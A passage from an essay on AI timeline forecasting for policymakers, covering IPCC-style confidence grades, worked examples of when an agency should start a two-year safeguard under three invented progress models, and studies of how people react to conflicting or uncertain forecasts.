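An assessor should therefore grade a finding about effects separately from one about when the milestone arrives. Someone can consistently expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and large economic effects only in the 2040s, and a forecast that averages the two dates is wrong about both. The questions are partly linked, because slow adoption by businesses would leave developers with less revenue to spend on computing, which could delay the milestone. That delay belongs in the row for shortages.

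### Whether grades give weak evidence false authority

The specimen's close resemblance to an IPCC table could be a reason not to publish it. The IPCC's terms are respected because large teams apply them to thousands of studies under outside review. "Medium confidence" from a few people reading blog posts is a much weaker claim, but a minister may not notice the difference. Katzav's team thinks the phrase suggests more measurement than has taken place even in climate science. Readers also misread defined terms, as all five regional teams in Kopp's study did with "likely".

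This risk is real, but it is worse for ungraded forecasts. In August, readers had three medians for the Automated Coder, each precise to the month, from authors who felt "somewhat more confident". Lifland and colleagues wrote that people disagree strongly about how far the trend accelerates, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. Under the 2010 rules, a forecast with so little agreement on the shape of the curve would probably have received the lowest grade, "limited evidence, low agreement", and no median, which would have reduced its authority.

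That works only if somebody is willing to give low grades, and forecasters who grade their own work have an obvious reason not to. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict. Graders should also be independent of the forecasters. The field is so small that some graders would have to come from outside it, perhaps from statistics, economics or climate science. They would know less about AI, so the forecasters would need to explain each step to them.

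Printing the grade in the same sentence as the finding would also help, as would never publishing a headline date when the rules don't allow one. Journalists could still quote a single row from the table, but they would have to choose which one.

People can test confidence grades by checking whether high-confidence findings survive the next few updates more often than low-confidence ones. If they don't, the grades are useless and the graders should stop issuing them. Climate scientists may wait decades for that check. AI results go out of date within months, so an AI assessment that published its grades every quarter could complete a first check in about two years.

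## What graded forecasts would change for policymakers

A minister can use the three invented models to check what difference grading would make to a decision, because every number in them is given. In those models, AI reaches the milestone after 26 to 39 months if progress speeds up (model B), 40 to 60 months if it stays steady (model A) and 64 to 96 months if it slows down (model C).

### When to start a two-year project

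Suppose an agency wants a safeguard, such as a laboratory that can test AI systems for dangerous abilities, in place before the milestone arrives. The safeguard takes 24 months to build, so if the agency starts now, it will finish two months before the earliest arrival date that any model forecasts.

If the agency starts work on the safeguard in 12 months, it will finish in month 36. Under model B, the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time from month 26.1 to month 39.1, so the safeguard would be late in about 76% of cases ((36 − 26.1) / 13.0). It would never be late under A or C. If the agency instead aimed for the pooled median of 50 months and started in month 26, the safeguard would be late in every B case and half of the A cases.

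| Start | Finish | Chance of being late, equal weights | With 60% on B | With 60% on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 24 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| In 12 months | Month 36 | 25% | 46% | 15% |
| In 26 months | Month 50 | 50% | 70% | 30% |

The result in the bottom row comes from aiming for the median, not from pooling. Anyone who aims for the median of a curve accepts an even chance of being late, however the forecaster made the curve. An agency that accepts the equal weights can read the 25% from the pooled curve at month 36. If being late would cause £100 million of harm and waiting a year would save £20 million, the expected harm from waiting is about £25 million, so the agency should start now. It would reach the same answer with the three separate curves.

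Separate curves help if officials dispute the weights. If an official puts 60% on C, the expected harm from waiting falls to £15 million and waiting becomes the better choice. Officials can then see that they disagree about whether progress will slow, not about the value of the laboratory.

Separate curves, unlike the pooled curve, also let the agency work out which research is worth paying for. If it could learn today which model is right, it would need to spend the £20 million only under B, which has a one-in-three chance of being right, and would save £13.3 million on average. If it could learn the exact length of the first doubling but not the model, it could safely wait only when that doubling takes more than about 5.5 months, and would save £4.7 million on average. For this agency, finding out whether the doublings are getting shorter is therefore worth nearly three times as much as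 a perfect measurement of today's pace.

### Waiting for a trigger

Officials who can't agree on the weights may prefer to wait for a sign that progress is fast. Suppose they agree to start building after four doublings, when AI can do a task that takes a person 160 hours, or about four working weeks. The table assumes the first doubling takes 5 months.

| Model | Trigger | Safeguard ready | Milestone arrives | Result |
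|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, speeding up | Month 17 | Month 41 | Month 33 | Late |
| A, steady | Month 20 | Month 44 | Month 50 | In time |
| C, slowing down | Month 23 | Month 47 | Month 80 | In time |

The trigger fails in the case it was meant for, although it works where the agency has plenty of time anyway. An earlier trigger wouldn't solve this. To finish in time under B, the agency has to start by about month 8.6, before the second doubling is complete. The first doubling takes 5 months in all three models, so the agency would have almost no way to tell them apart at that stage.

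A better remedy is for the agency to do half the work now, such as designing the laboratory, hiring staff and obtaining legal powers, and leave 12 months of work until after the trigger. It would then finish in time under all three models, whether the first doubling takes 4 months or 6, though with only nine days to spare in the tightest case. If progress were slow, the agency could put off the expensive half, much as London's flood plan allows.

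Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND study reviews AI forecasting for policymakers, recommend explicit triggers for rethinking plans. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them.

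Their software trigger could soon provide an example. At the pace Faisal reports, AI would manage two-week tasks around March 2027. On Naam's figures, horizons for OpenAI's own research tasks are far shorter. Officials could therefore claim or deny that AI had crossed the threshold, depending on whether they wanted to act or wait. Governments can prevent some of this by naming in advance the test, the success rate and the organisation that will measure it.

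Rethinking also takes time. If officials spent three months on it after the trigger, the half-built safeguard would be late in about 44% of model B's cases. Automatic responses are risky for the reasons RAND gives, but if a trigger only starts a discussion, the schedule needs to allow time for it.

### Testing one plan against many futures

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, lets people compare plans without first agreeing on probabilities. It grew partly out of an argument over combat simulations. In April 1982 a British fleet set sail for the Falkland Islands, a voyage of about two months, and sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight, not predictions. Lempert and colleagues came to think that the sceptics should instead have asked whether the models could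 help the British decide which forces to bring.

The analysts first list the goals, possible plans and uncertainties, and build a model that connects them. They test every plan against many possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. The people responsible then revise the plans, and the analysts test them again.

| Plan | Late under B | Late under A | Late under C |
|---|---|---|---|
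| Start now | Never | Never | Never |
| Start in 12 months | 76% of cases | Never | Never |
| Start in 26 months | Always | Half of cases | Never |
| Start after the trigger | Always | Never | Never |
| Half now, half after the trigger | Never | Never | Never |

The table does not weight the three models. A fuller analysis would include more models, varying how much shorter or longer each doubling is than the last. With a first doubling of 5 months, a plan to start in a year fails if each doubling is more than about 7.6% shorter than the one before. Officials who could never agree on a probability for model B might find it easier to discuss whether a 7.6% shortening is believable.

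Even starting now is too late if each doubling takes over about 18% less time than the one before. titotal's most extreme curve used 20%. Actual progress has since been slower than that curve, but the example shows that "never late" is true only of the futures someone chose to test. If the range of futures is wide enough, every plan fails in at least one. Choosing the plan that survives the most futures would give each future equal weight, which brings back the arbitrary weights the method was supposed to avoid. Lempert's approach instead shows decision makers the trade-offs and lets them choose.

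Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that using several models and involving the people affected could repair policy debates that have broken down. One practical reason to think so is that a plan that works for most dates is harder to attack than a policy that depends on one predicted date, since opponents of that policy only have to cast doubt on the date.

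AI policy seems to have made little use of the method. The forum post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* says its author had seen many probabilistic AI timelines but no computational modelling of this kind, although suitable software exists.

### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

The economist Brian Hill, who helped devise the nested sets of probability curves, proposed that the more decision makers stand to lose, the more confidence they should require, and so the wider the set of curves they should consider. One version of the rule judges each option by its worst expected result within that set.

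Suppose the equal weights deserve medium confidence. To reach high confidence, the agency must also allow for a weight of 60% on B or on C. Being late would again cost £100 million, but waiting a year would now save £30 million. If medium confidence is enough for a decision of this size, the agency waits, because the expected loss from waiting is £25 million, less than the £30 million saved.

If both sums were 100 times larger, waiting would save £3 billion and being late would cost £10 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation would give the same answer, because the ratio hasn't changed. Under Hill's rule, though, a decision this large may call for high confidence. With 60% on B, the expected harm from waiting is about £4.6 billion, so the agency would start now.

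Under this rule, confidence grades can affect a decision in ways that probabilities alone can't. But the result depends on what counts as one decision. An agency with a hundred separate £100 million safeguards, all needed before the same milestone, would wait on each one, even though together they amount to the £10 billion case. Someone also has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Nobody seems to have published nested sets for AI timelines, so for now a minister could apply the rule only to hypothetical ones.

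### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues disclose that three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, drafted most of their report. Human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. Using these models is in tension with the report's call for forecasters to be independent of AI companies, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make them. Readers can still judge the arguments for themselves, but they have more reason to check the evidence against its original sources.

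One of the most useful recommendations is to make forecasts conditional on what governments do. Suppose a licensing rule delayed the invented milestone by six months in every model. With the models weighted equally, a safeguard begun in 12 months would then be late in about 10% of cases instead of 25%, and a minister could compare that gain with the cost of the rule. Forecasters need a model of causes to estimate such effects. They can't use a trend line through METR's results, because it has no term for computing, money or staff.

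Sarma and colleagues would also match each policy to the evidence it needs. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can demonstrably do, and should do so before its release, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline. Help for workers who lose their jobs can wait until the effects on employment are measurable. But governments need years to pass the laws and build the retraining programmes, so they should prepare those early, as in the half-now plan.

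The usual argument for preparing early is that being unprepared does more harm than preparing too soon. If transformative AI came in 2050, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would only have bought its testing laboratories and expertise early. Sarma and colleagues also present the opposing case that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and hinder defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument for preparing early can justify almost any amount of spending.

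In a discussion under Toby Ord's essay on broad timelines, which Forethought published, one reader argued that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because such work generally does little harm if AI takes longer. Another doubted this, since companies such as Anthropic use the belief that AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves. If that is right, another drawback of preparing for an early arrival is that it can help cause one.

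RAND's proposal goes beyond the replication and red teams mentioned earlier by giving universities, governments and civil society each some capacity for independent validation, so that the work would continue if one institution lost interest. Validation might show an agency deciding about the safeguard which of its models to drop.

Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest timelines, events would overtake most of this agenda. The specimen assessment above uses real forecasts to illustrate this problem. A safeguard that takes 24 months to prepare, begun in December 2026, would be ready in December 2028, later than every date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the rows for continued trends and accelerating progress. Only the row for shortages includes later dates. An agency that takes all three rows seriously therefore has to look for safeguards it can finish within months, or for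 ways to delay the milestone. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend prioritizing actions governments can carry out quickly and reject waiting for consensus, much as Ord rejects waiting for certainty.

### How the British government uses its scenarios

The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its 2023 AI scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It wants the 2026 set to be a shared baseline for the whole government and offers to help departments apply it. Officials are supposed to consider what each scenario would mean for their own area.

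This is a real case of a government planning with AI forecasts. Like robust decision making, it tests policies against several futures without assigning them probabilities. But the scenarios focus on outcomes by 2030. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by then. An official with a two-year project needs to know whether that happens in 2028 or late in 2029, because a project begun in 2027 might be finished in time only if it happens at the later date. The office's account also covers how the scenarios were used, not whether they improved decisions.

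Evidence from the United States is weaker. One commenter on Ord's essay writes that Vice-President JD Vance has apparently read the AI Futures Project's work, but we can't infer from this whether the work affected any policy.

### How people react when forecasts conflict

A government that accepts all of this might still worry that the public, or its own ministers, will react badly to forecasts that disagree. Psychologists have tested some of these reactions, mostly with climate forecasts and official statistics.

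Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, gave 130 students two experts' projections of sea level rise at ports in southern California over 50 years. Every student saw three versions with the same span and average.

| Version | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average confidence (1–7) | Average width of the student's own range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise but agreeing | 10–40 inches | 10–40 inches | 4.28 | 23.3 inches |
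| Precise but conflicting | 10 inches | 40 inches | 3.78 | 21.7 inches |
| Imprecise and conflicting | 10–25 inches | 25–40 inches | 3.98 | 20.1 inches |

Students rated the precise but conflicting forecasts worst on qualities such as credibility and completeness. In every version, the students also gave ranges narrower than the experts' 30 inches, and these were narrowest when the experts' two ranges met at 25 inches. The students may have focused on the one value that both experts allowed. Readers of the three AI models could make a similar mistake by settling on model A just because it is in the middle.

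The researchers also told some students that both projections came from one climate model and others that they came from two. The difference had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. So a forecaster who writes "these dates come from different models" shouldn't expect that phrase to change how people read the numbers.

A follow-up with 937 valid online responses tested 30 pairs of ranges. People rated overlapping ranges much like agreement, and ranges that only touched or were separate much like open conflict. The three AI ranges don't overlap, so many readers would probably see a conflict between experts. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a more recent study, similarly found that participants felt less certain when information conflicted than when it was ambiguous, and had a weaker preference for options with conflicting information.

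Policymakers may react differently. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them active negotiators, to estimate the chances of different amounts of warming by 2100. The researchers then showed them climate models' forecasts in one of three formats and asked again. The policymakers' new estimates stayed closer to their original ones than to the forecasts, and 18% didn't change any of their four estimates.

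Policymakers moved their estimates closer to the models' forecasts when a graph showed a dot for each model as well as the overall range, except in their estimate for warming above 4°C. The format made no significant difference to 140 business students, so tests on students may not predict how ministers will respond.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to publish separate models, but it has limits. The dots all belonged to one ensemble inside one range, which looks less like a dispute than three separate curves would. Bosetti and colleagues also treat the spread of models as the answer that a rational non-expert should adopt. The IPCC trusts that spread less, as its downgraded temperature ranges show, so some policymakers who allowed for more uncertainty than the graph showed may have been right.

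### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Officials may also fear that a range will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short news-style texts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. The texts gave a single number, a number and its range, or a number and a warning that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

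| Effect compared with a single number | With a numerical range | With a warning in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust only a little, and the verbal warning reduced it more. In the migration experiment, people's prior attitudes affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. The team then ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the estimate of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

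In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics. A range lowered trust in the number slightly, if at all, and had no effect on trust in the source. Averages can hide differences between people, though. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of the opposite.

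These experiments were about present-day facts, and each range came from one source, so we can't infer from them how people would react to rival forecasts of the future. But they strengthen the case for printing numbers beside the words wherever the rules allow. "Limited evidence, low agreement" comes with no numbers, so it may reduce trust somewhat. That could be appropriate, because readers told that a forecast has weak support should rely on it less.

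### Whether visible disagreement excuses delay

The most serious worry is that separate forecasts will give governments a reason to do nothing. Benjamin and Budescu cite research in which people who thought scientists disagreed about climate change were less willing to support action on it. They also describe how local groups in North Carolina, fearing for property values, campaigned against an official report that projected 39 inches of sea-level rise by 2100. The government then banned policies based on such projections.

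Benjamin and Budescu blame the backlash on the projection being too precise. But the projection included a range of 15 to 55 inches, and the campaigners had money at stake however it was presented. The case shows that a forecast can provoke a backlash without any visible disagreement between models, so publishing a single estimate does not prevent one.

Disagreement between forecasts can also make people more careful. In an experiment that Benjamin and Budescu describe, insurers received risk estimates from two firms. For catastrophic risks such as floods, they tended to charge higher premiums when the firms disagreed than when both gave the same wide range. They did the reverse for house fires. If ministers thought about AI as insurers think about floods, disagreement would lead them to spend more on protection. But ministers don't lose money on their mistakes as insurers do, so they may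 be less cautious.

An experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggests that the dates in AI forecasts have little influence on which policies the public demands. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that they told some of 2,440 American adults that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. Shorter timelines generally didn't raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the paper's abstract reports more concern only when the three groups given dates are combined and compared with the group given none.

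In Menon and Zhang's study, changing the forecast by 34 years hardly moved opinion on policy, so a single early date is unlikely to create much public pressure that would be lost by giving several dates instead. But they didn't show anyone conflicting forecasts, and ministers may be more sensitive to dates than voters are.

Forecasters can reduce the risk by starting with what the models have in common. People judge agreement by overlap, and the three AI models' implications for the safeguard overlap more than their dates do. Forecasters could open an assessment by stating that a safeguard begun now would be ready in time under all three models, while one begun in a year would probably be late if progress is speeding up. They could then give the three ranges of dates. A minister who wanted to delay would have to explain why the fast model is wrong, rather than just point out that the experts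 disagree.
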